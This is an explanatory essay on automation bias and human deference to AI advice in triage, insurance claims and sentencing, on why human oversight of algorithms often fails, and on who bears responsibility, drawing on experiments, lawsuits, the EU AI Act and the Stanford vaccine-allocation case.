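Clinicians may sometimes see that advice is bad and follow it anyway, although these experiments can easily give the impression that they follow it because they fail to see the problem. In conscious deference, a clinician doubts a recommendation but accepts it because disagreeing would be hard to defend.

Suppose the tool puts an elderly man at level 3, but his daughter tells the nurse that he isn't himself today, and the nurse leans towards the more urgent level 2. If the nurse overrides the tool and the man turns out to be fine, a manager may ask why he was given a monitored bed. If the nurse follows the tool and he collapses in the waiting room, the record will show that the nurse did what the software recommended. It is far from clear that this would protect the nurse in a legal dispute, but a nurse with a minute to decide may well expect it to.

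The pressure can be expressed in the same way as a threshold. Let q be the nurse's confidence that the tool is wrong. A nurse who wanted only to avoid blame would override it when:

q > blame for a wrong override / (blame for a wrong override + blame for a wrong acceptance)

If the hospital blames nurses equally for overriding correct advice and for following wrong advice, a nurse overrides the tool when more than 50% sure that it is wrong. If it blames a wrong override three times as much, the nurse needs to be more than 75% sure. A nurse who is 70% sure would then follow advice that they think is probably wrong. Most nurses care about much more than blame, so the real effect should be smaller. It would be largest in close cases, where the nurse has a suspicion but no measurement to support it.

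Conscious deference and automation bias look identical in a hospital's records but need different remedies. A traffic light may help a nurse who has missed a mistake, but a nurse who has already spotted it needs to be able to override the tool without being penalised. Sánchez cites a recommendation by Sokol, who writes on professional ethics, that clinicians should be ready to justify accepting AI advice as well as rejecting it, which would at least make the two choices equally demanding.

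The nurse in this example made a judgement but handed over responsibility for acting on it. This is closer to Chowdhury's sense of moral outsourcing than to Hassen's.

Experiments with fictional patients probably understate this behaviour, because participants do not face complaints or irritated colleagues afterwards. A better test would record clinicians' private judgements before they saw the advice, then require only some of them to explain in writing any decision to override it. If those clinicians abandoned more of their correct judgements than the others did, the requirement would be the likely cause.

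### Errors of fact and ethical choices

In almost all of these studies, the researchers could mark an answer as right or wrong, because a mammogram belongs in a particular category and a patient either goes to intensive care or doesn't. There is no comparable way to settle whether patients at greater risk should be treated before patients in more pain.

The results may therefore not carry over to ethical choices. Clinicians might defer less on these, because many people feel entitled to their own opinions about moral questions but not about mammograms. But they might defer more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people are more likely to follow an algorithm when its output is harder to check. A radiologist can re-examine the part of the image that the software marked, but a nurse has no similar way to check whether triage software gives pain enough weight.

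The remedy tested with ChatGPT-5.1 would not transfer easily either. Its traffic light showed whether other models rated a recommendation as accurate. If three models all ranked risk above pain, that would show only that they had similar priorities, perhaps because they were trained on similar text.

Facts and values can also be hard to separate within a single recommendation. Wong and Wong instructed their language model to consider context that might move a patient up or down, including frailty and social circumstances. Suppose it moves a frail woman who lives alone from level 4 to level 3. The change could reflect a prediction that she is more likely to deteriorate, or a judgement that people with nobody at home deserve more help. In the test, a recommendation counted as correct if it matched the level the experienced nurses chose, so any values those nurses applied became part of the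 right answer.

There is little research on the ethics of triage with AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using AI. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis and only 20 screening or triage. About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result, usually on a short-term measure such as accuracy or speed. Researchers often discussed accountability and other ethical issues but rarely tested them.

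A direct test could use a ventilator shortage. Suppose two patients will die without the one remaining ventilator. A man of 70 has a 60% chance of surviving with it, and a woman of 35 has a 50% chance. A doctor trying to save the most lives should choose the man, while one trying to save the most years of life would probably choose the woman. Researchers could ask doctors to choose, show each of them AI advice favouring a randomly chosen patient, and ask again. A control group would choose twice without advice. If doctors moved towards whichever patient the AI recommended, the advice would have changed their ethical judgement without misleading them about any fact.

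Landes and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ordinary dilemmas, such as the laptop promised to an uncle, and found that people's answers did change. Doctors might be harder to sway because of their training and because they may have thought about rationing before, but they might be easier to sway at the end of a night shift, when following a recommendation spares them a dreadful choice.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose battlefield triage as a setting for its In the Moment programme because experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first without any of them being wrong. The programme compares an algorithm's choices with those of trusted human decision-makers instead of scoring them against a right answer. It also studies whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm whose priorities resemble their own.

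That approach gives the ethical choice due weight, but it tests something different from the ventilator experiment. A close match would show that the algorithm tends to decide as a particular medic would, but not that the medic's priorities were good or that the medic would keep examining them after handing over the decisions. A medic who always treated the youngest first might be very comfortable with an algorithm that did the same, but a wounded 50-year-old soldier would have reason to object to both.

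## How does deference weaken human oversight?

Hospitals, insurers and governments often defend their use of AI by pointing out that a person checks its recommendations. The check is useful only if that person sometimes disagrees, and for good reasons. If a nurse accepts every triage ranking, patients are seen in the same order as if nobody were checking.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only with four things:

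- Causal power: the nurse can change what happens to the patient. A stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that colleagues routinely ignore, gives no real power.
- Epistemic access: the nurse knows enough about the patient and the software to recognise a risk and to see what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the nurse can pay attention, choose what to do and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the nurse wants to reduce the risk, and isn't indifferent or pursuing some other aim.

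People who lack time may lose the things on the list, even though time is not one of them. A nurse with only a few seconds per patient can't learn much, and has no power to intervene if the chance passes in a moment.

Deference tends to weaken the overseer's knowledge of the case first. A nurse who expects to accept an AI's ranking of patients has little reason to ask a man with a fever when he began to feel ill, or to look again at a woman with a broken wrist. Even a nurse who does look may see what the ranking suggests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees that software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, and then mostly notices facts that fit the rating.

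People then become less attentive, partly because the software is good. When a system rarely fails, it makes sense to attend to other work, and for a long time nothing bad happens. Psychologists call the resulting habit "learned carelessness". Even a conscientious nurse may find it impossible to stay alert for a mistake that appears once a fortnight.

Nurses can become less willing to oversee the ranking as they come to regard it as the software's job. Paperwork can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone if they think they couldn't justify changing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that people are more likely to have good intentions when their work is satisfying and motivating, though designers can't rule out bad ones.

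People who defer to an AI usually keep the formal power to override it, since the button stays on the screen. But colleagues may stop expecting anyone to use it. Suppose managers notice that nurses accept 97% of an AI's patient rankings within ten seconds. The managers might reasonably plan the rota around ten seconds per patient, and porters might start moving patients before the nurse has confirmed the order. A nurse who wanted to override the ranking would then have to hold up the queue and undo other people's work. Deference can therefore leave nurses with less time and practical power to override later rankings.

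### A shortcut or too much trust?

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two explanations that psychologists give for automation bias. One is that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut, to save the effort of looking for other information. The other is that they trust the machine more than its performance justifies.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, which differ in how people treat contrary evidence. A nurse who never looks up from the screen, and so misses that a patient's lips are turning blue, has taken a shortcut, which is the weak form. A nurse who sees the patient's lips but assumes the software must know better trusts it too much, which is the strong form. The researchers regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as a kind of deference, in which people give up their duty to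 exercise judgement.

People who defer to an automated system can act on its wrong advice or miss problems it fails to flag. Both happened in an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, students made 65.8% more mistakes by following wrong advice than they did with no advice, and 33.3% more by missing a problem the system had failed to flag. One reason was that they checked less of the information that would have exposed the error.

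Another experiment tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts switched from their own assessment to a conflicting figure from the AI. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times, so they would have done slightly better by never switching. Time pressure made the errors from harmful switches larger, but did not make those switches more frequent.

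Whether people follow advice can also depend on how it is labelled. In a game about whether to cooperate with a stranger, participants first used a record of the stranger's past choices to judge how likely the stranger was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. In the experiments on moral advice described earlier, however, people followed humans and AI about equally, so whether an AI label makes people more likely to follow advice may depend on the task.

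Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can actually do, however confident the user feels. This is their reply to a possible objection, that an unsure pathologist is sensible to defer to a good system. They judge whether trust is excessive by whether decisions turn out right. That test works over many cases but not for a single one, because anyone who relies on a good but imperfect system will occasionally make a mistake by following it.

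Their example of a loan officer is more persuasive because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the software. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. The software rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the software's training data included too few people with that kind of income, but follows the rating anyway because the software is usually right.

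People sometimes defer to a tool to protect themselves, rather than because they trust it or are taking a mental shortcut. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools that predict reoffending were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use them because it made their decisions less risky for them personally and professionally. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this conscious deference, described in the previous section, as automation bias.

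### When review adds mistakes

Oversight can also fail when the overseer is reasonably alert. Suppose a system gives the wrong recommendation in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct recommendations. The final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first part is the system's errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients, assuming the reviewer overrides 2% of correct recommendations.

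| System and reviewer | System's errors | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errs in 10% of cases; reviewer corrects 30% of errors | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 (8.8%) |
| Same system; reviewer corrects 15% | 100 | 15 | 18 | 103 (10.3%) |
| System errs in 2% of cases; reviewer corrects 30% | 20 | 6 | About 20 | About 34 (3.4%) |

With the weaker system, the reviewer helps a little when correcting 30% of errors, but if that share falls to 15%, the hospital would do better without review. With the better system, a reviewer as skilled as the one in the first row makes the results considerably worse, because there are few errors to find and many correct recommendations to wrongly change.

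Human review reduces errors only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce by overriding correct recommendations. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of correct recommendations must catch more than 18% of the system's errors if the system is wrong 10% of the time, and more than 98% if it is wrong 2% of the time. So if a hospital upgrades to more accurate software without changing its review process, reviews that used to reduce errors may start to add them.

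In the second row, the reviewer catches fewer errors but interferes with correct recommendations as often as before. Deference usually lowers both rates. If both halve, to 15% and 1%, the final error rate is 9.4%, which is better than with no review but only half the original benefit. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves the rate at 10%, so complete deference makes review useless rather than harmful. With the better system, complete deference would be an improvement. This fits Smith's point that following good advice is often rational.

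Some real reviewers improve on a good system. In the three American emergency departments, the nurses who usually agreed with the triage tool did so.

The formula treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the six corrected errors in the last row were missed deteriorations and the 20 added errors were unnecessary calls to a senior doctor. A hospital that considered a missed deterioration nineteen times as bad as a false alarm would want that reviewer, even though the total number of errors went up.

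Measuring wrongful overrides also requires a known right answer, which an ethical question may lack. Suppose a hospital counts a decision as correct when the sicker patient goes first. If a nurse overrides the AI to put a woman with a broken wrist ahead because of her pain, the hospital will record a wrongful override. Yet the nurse may have judged well, and may have been the only person that night to consider whether pain should count. Training staff to reduce wrongful overrides would discourage them from making this kind of judgement.

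### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that a person keep discretion over the final decision, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about algorithms that governments should have improved or rejected.

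Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. According to Green, neither explanations of the output nor training reliably stops people from following wrong advice.

American judges often make the opposite mistake. In several places, they have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Whether more detention is an error depends partly on how we weigh liberty against public safety, but the racial difference is hard to defend however we weigh them.

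Green also cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. Those who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors, apparently without realising it. This matters for moral outsourcing because the score changed what people cared about as well as what they expected to happen. A nurse who sees a figure for risk but none for pain might come to care less about pain, even while rejecting some of the rankings.

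Green's main legal example is a 2016 case, *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that judges have no reason to see a score that may never change a sentence, and that if a score may change a sentence, a judge's involvement does not remove the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness. The court could answer that a score might properly change some sentences and not others, but it would then need evidence that judges can tell which ones.

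Governments can also promote an algorithm while playing down its role. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When critics raised concerns, the service said the algorithm was only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

The formula shows how this could mislead a hospital. Suppose nurses working without software would make mistakes in 8% of cases. The hospital knows that the software alone is wrong in 10% of cases, and buys it only because a nurse will check each recommendation. The combined error rate is 8.8%. The nurses' review catches some of the software's errors, but patients are worse off than before the hospital bought it.

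Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence against human oversight serious but the overall picture mixed. In some studies, operators caught a system's errors. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child-protection screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. System design can also help. In one approach, the system offers a short list that contains the right answer with a known probability, and a person chooses only when the list has more than one entry. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they chose from this list than when they chose freely. People can therefore sometimes oversee algorithms well, although Green is right that their presence guarantees little.

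Demanding more overrides would not solve the problem. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated, but the judges who kept defendants in jail often disagreed with the algorithm. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that overseers without training or authority could be worse than none, because they give the system false legitimacy. They add that moral outsourcing adds to the problem because developers and institutions can then blame the algorithm.

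### Health insurers and the doctor's signature

Two American insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, face lawsuits over whether their doctors genuinely reviewed decisions that software had prepared. Both deny wrongdoing.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that doctors at Cigna rejected claims without looking at the patient's file. They used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". "We literally click and submit," said a doctor who had since left the company. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Courthouse News adds that a single doctor would deny as many as 60,000 claims a month, which would take 20 hours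 at that speed.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. If the figures are right, the doctors could reject what the system proposed but didn't know enough about each case to judge when they should. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits are wrong about how the process works and when the company uses it. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label hardly matters for oversight, since doctors can approve the output of a simple list of rules just as blindly.

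Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They argue that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, according to the benefits consultancy NFP (2025). The US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed one claim under federal benefits law for every plaintiff and two further claims for three of them, but let the rest of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026).

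The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate became the lead plaintiff in *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), which accuses the company of using AI in place of medical professionals to deny elderly patients care it owed them.

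The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. An estimate based on how long similar people stayed can't establish how much recovery Lokken was entitled to, or when it was fair to stop paying. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the problem differs from the one alleged at Cigna, because even a reviewer who read the whole file and concluded that the patient needed another fortnight would have had a strong personal reason not to approve it.

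UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum disputes this, saying that nH Predict supports care and does not decide claims, and that qualified physicians determine medical necessity under federal guidance, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

The often-repeated "90% error rate" for nH Predict is misleading. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If the company denied 100,000 claims, about 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win, but we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and reversals are common across the industry. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of all Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of the time.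 The low appeal rate is still worrying, because it means that a later human review rarely makes up for a poor initial one.

A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the company naviHealth and the software naviHealth built, nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

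The court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it allowed two contract claims to continue. Those two are based on UnitedHealthcare's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including performance reviews and pay data for the medical directors and care coordinators who worked on the coverage claims. The judge refused to make it disclose the software's source code, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. Staff records may be better evidence of whether the review was genuine, since source code would not show what happened to a doctor who disagreed with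 the software.

The plaintiffs also argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they were promised. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which broadly limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company had waited too long. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the defence in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. As of September 2026, neither case had resolved whether the insurer's doctors had exercised real judgement.

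### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures should suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system operates.

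Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on a system automatically or too much. Awareness may not be enough, since people in the moral advice experiments knew they had received advice and still underestimated its effect. The article covers power and understanding fairly thoroughly, but its list of what overseers must be able to do sets no minimum time per case and does not mention incentives. An insurer could provide an override button and good training but still penalise staff who used the button.

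A stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Such a rule might have spared Randal Quran Reid six days in jail. However, EU or national law can exempt the police from the requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

The EU originally planned to apply Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements until no later than December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU revised the timetable in 2026.

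Regulators will find it hard to tell who is complying with human oversight rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how often they catch errors and override them correctly.

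Checklists are easy to apply, but they can overlook whether people use the control they have. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into practical checks, includes one to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time. The check is sensible, but Cigna's doctors might well have passed it, since each of them could presumably have refused to sign off.

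Measuring performance would come much closer to the law's purpose because it would estimate *c* and *w* in the formula, but it is expensive. A system that errs in 2% of cases produces only 20 errors in every 1,000, so researchers would probably have to plant some in simulated cases. If a nurse caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the nurse's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 40%. Langer and colleagues point out that the results may not carry over to another workplace, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by testing performance when a checklist gives an unclear result.

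They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best one available. The problem is worst where the law aims at something like fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Researchers could test whether a nurse notices a false oxygen reading. But to test whether the nurse notices that the software gives pain too little weight, they would first have to decide how much weight pain deserves.

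## Who is responsible when the judgement is handed over?

Philosophers commonly hold a person morally responsible for an action only if the person had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, trace these two conditions back to Aristotle. People who lost control through their own recklessness, or who didn't know because they were negligent, have no excuse.

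Clinical AI weakens both conditions, control and understanding. Habli and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Electronic records miss some of the fluid a patient loses, so the system could recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly swollen with it. A doctor who can see the swelling knows enough to refuse. But if the recommendation is wrong for a reason nobody at the bedside can detect, the doctor controls only whether to accept it. Doctors could work out the right dose themselves every time, but then the system would add little. If they accepted its advice blindly, they would give up what control and understanding they had.

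An effective overseer needs much the same things, but when they are missing and a patient is harmed, someone still has to work out who should be held responsible.

### Nobody, the operator or the organisation

People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this does not work for machines that learn, because the manufacturer and operator cannot predict what the machine will do. If it causes harm, nobody has enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. He thought society must either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

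One reply is that people already answer for things they can't predict. Dog owners are responsible for damage their dogs do, even when they could not have foreseen it. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, add that clinical AI tends to produce too many candidates for responsibility, including developers, hospitals, doctors and software suppliers. Hospitals are used to having several responsible parties. In Germany, a patient's doctor, the medical director and the hospital may all have to answer for the same bad outcome. Bleher and Braun think a gap in responsibility opens only when institutions manage this badly, so that everyone waits for someone else to act.

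A person can also get too much of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas an operator who becomes a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame and so protects the technology, and the people behind it, from criticism.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the blockages that started the trouble. Early headlines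 blamed "human error" by the operators. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but they knew far less than the blame implied.

Agency laundering, mentioned earlier, is something people do to avoid answering for a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, say that a person or organisation launders its agency when:

1. it is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
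2. it gives something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, a part in causing the outcome;
3. it presents that thing as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable;
4. it thereby hides how far it caused the outcome itself;
5. it therefore fails to give a proper account of what happened.

Suppose the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She launders her agency if she appoints a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the teachers that the committee decided. She would not have laundered her agency if she had set up the committee because she believed in democratic government, even if she could have predicted the vote. She would then have had to explain only her decision to set up the committee.

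Rubel and colleagues find the same pattern in Houston, where the school district used software to score teachers by their pupils' test results and dismissed many of those rated ineffective. The district would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score because that would have meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone. It defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but pupils' progress is not the same as their teacher's contribution to it.

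They think the Wisconsin Supreme Court avoided laundering in the *Loomis* case by requiring judges who consult a risk score to support their sentences with independent reasons. Green, as described earlier, thinks the ruling is too reassuring. Both views can be right, since a judge might give a full and honest account of a bad decision.

| Diagnosis | Who had enough control and knowledge? | What goes wrong? |
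|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | There is nobody it would be fair to blame |
| Moral crumple zone | Mostly people other than the operator | The operator takes most of the blame |
| Agency laundering | The person or organisation that brought in the system | They avoid having to explain themselves |

It matters which diagnosis is right, because an organisation can use the first, a responsibility gap, as an excuse. Rubel and colleagues imagine a company that sells a robotic toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. When a child is hurt, the company says that the toy learns for itself and nobody could have predicted the injury. Even if nobody predicted that particular fall, the company chose to sell a heavy, unpredictable machine for use around small children, so it would be laundering its agency by claiming a responsibility gap.

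### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used an algorithm to decide which staff would get the 5,000 doses in its first round of Covid-19 vaccines. The list included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. Many residents regularly treated Covid patients, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). The chief residents complained that the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

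The algorithm scored each employee from 0 to 3.48, and those with the highest scores came first. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that the algorithm favoured staff over 65 or under 25 and gave too little weight to exposure at work. Most residents are between those ages. They also rotate between units, and because the algorithm considered where people worked, having no fixed location apparently lowered their priority further.

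The formula contained a value judgement. According to Ross and Brodwin's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020), it seems to have aimed to prevent deaths rather than infections. That is a defensible aim, since Covid was much more dangerous to older people. But a 68-year-old doctor who sees patients by video is unlikely to catch the virus from them, so the formula may have served even that aim badly.

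Administrators at first blamed the algorithm, which is moral outsourcing in Chowdhury's original sense. Even if the fault lay in the algorithm, there was no responsibility gap, because the algorithm did not learn anything. Although critics complained about its complexity (BigDATAwire, 2020), people had written every rule, and the algorithm applied those rules as written.

Stanford's leaders could also have found out what the algorithm would do. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the leaders could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training, and seen at once how few residents would be vaccinated. This would have worked just as well for a learning system that nobody could explain, because people can count the residents on a list without understanding how it was produced. A triage nurse who gets one odd ranking during a night shift can't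 check the system this way, so a responsibility gap is more plausible there.

It is less clear what the leaders knew. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that most residents were among the first 10,000 people in the queue, but that leaders had not realised almost none were among the first 5,000. The chief residents, however, understood that leaders had identified the error on the Tuesday, three days before vaccinations began, and had decided not to correct it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to say whether leaders had known. The leaders met both conditions of responsibility if the residents were right. If Leonard was right, they didn't know about the error, but they easily could have, so their ignorance is a poor excuse.

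The case doesn't fit the moral crumple zone well either. After residents protested on the Friday, Stanford's leaders apologised and took "complete responsibility", rather than blaming someone junior. Sehgal later said the lists had been meant for review but "became published and interpreted as final", without saying who published them. If Stanford had blamed whichever employee sent them out, that person would have been in the crumple zone.

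Agency laundering fits the early explanation best. Stanford's leaders were responsible for distributing the vaccine, and they gave the algorithm a part in it. According to the chief residents' letter, the algorithm was meant to ensure "equity and justice", which is a morally relevant quality. By pointing to an error in the algorithm, the leaders drew attention away from the people who had chosen its weights and approved its results. This can count as agency laundering even if the leaders didn't want to exclude residents. Rubel and colleagues think Facebook laundered its agency over advertising aimed at antisemites, though they accept that Facebook never intended its system to be used that way.

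The apology ended much of this, but accepting responsibility does not explain how a decision was made. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that Stanford had not answered a request to explain its process. Leonard and Sehgal explained more over the following days, including how different weights would have favoured different staff. The leaders then asked individual departments to decide who was most at risk, and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated. The speed of the change is good evidence that people had been in control throughout.

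### Does delegating to a machine reduce blame?

Stanford's residents quickly rejected the idea that the algorithm was to blame. One told NPR in an email that "algorithms are made by people" and that those who approved the results were responsible. Other people may be more forgiving.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with 149 people at a German university in 2019. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a second set would determine a third person's pay. The second set came from another participant in 76 cases and, in the other 73, from an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to do as well as the people in the room. Third parties could add up to 40 units (€4) to the decision-maker's pay or take up to 40 away. They chose an amount for each possible decision and outcome before learning which had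 occurred.

When things went well, delegating made no significant difference to the reward. The table shows the average reward when the chosen answer was wrong and the third person lost out.

| Available alternative | Decision-maker used their own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 7.29 units | 8.26 units |
| An algorithm | 8.53 units | 12.96 units |

People who had delegated to the algorithm received about 4.4 units more than people who had failed by themselves, a statistically significant difference. People who had delegated to a person received only about one unit more, which was not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues concluded that decision-makers shed guilt more easily when they hand a task to a machine than to a person.

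The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The experiment measured how much money other people awarded, not how guilty anyone was or felt, and 4.4 units was worth only 44 cents. The researchers also didn't test whether the benefit of delegating to an algorithm was significantly larger than that of delegating to a person. Their figures suggest it was not, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five if there were no real difference.

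Participants made little use of the chance to avoid blame. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, not a significant difference. They were more likely to delegate when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which benefited the person whose pay was at stake.

People might behave worse when they have something to gain. In experiments published in Nature in 2025, Köbis and colleagues found that delegating to AI can make people more dishonest, especially when they can give the AI a general goal without telling it to cheat. An executive who tells software to cut the cost of claims without asking how would be in a similar position.

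Delegation can also affect how responsible people feel. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about who was responsible.

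People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and had less to do with causing the crash. People with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Although the one-action group felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the developer more responsible. They could have rejected the AI's choice but did so only about 3% of the time, perhaps because rejecting it would not have helped the drone.

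People can feel more or less responsible than they are. A nurse who had time to check a patient and chose not to is responsible for that choice, even if the nurse feels little responsibility. In the experiment, no one could have prevented the last crash by choosing a different action, so those with six choices had no more control over it than those with one. Having a choice still seems to have made people feel responsible.

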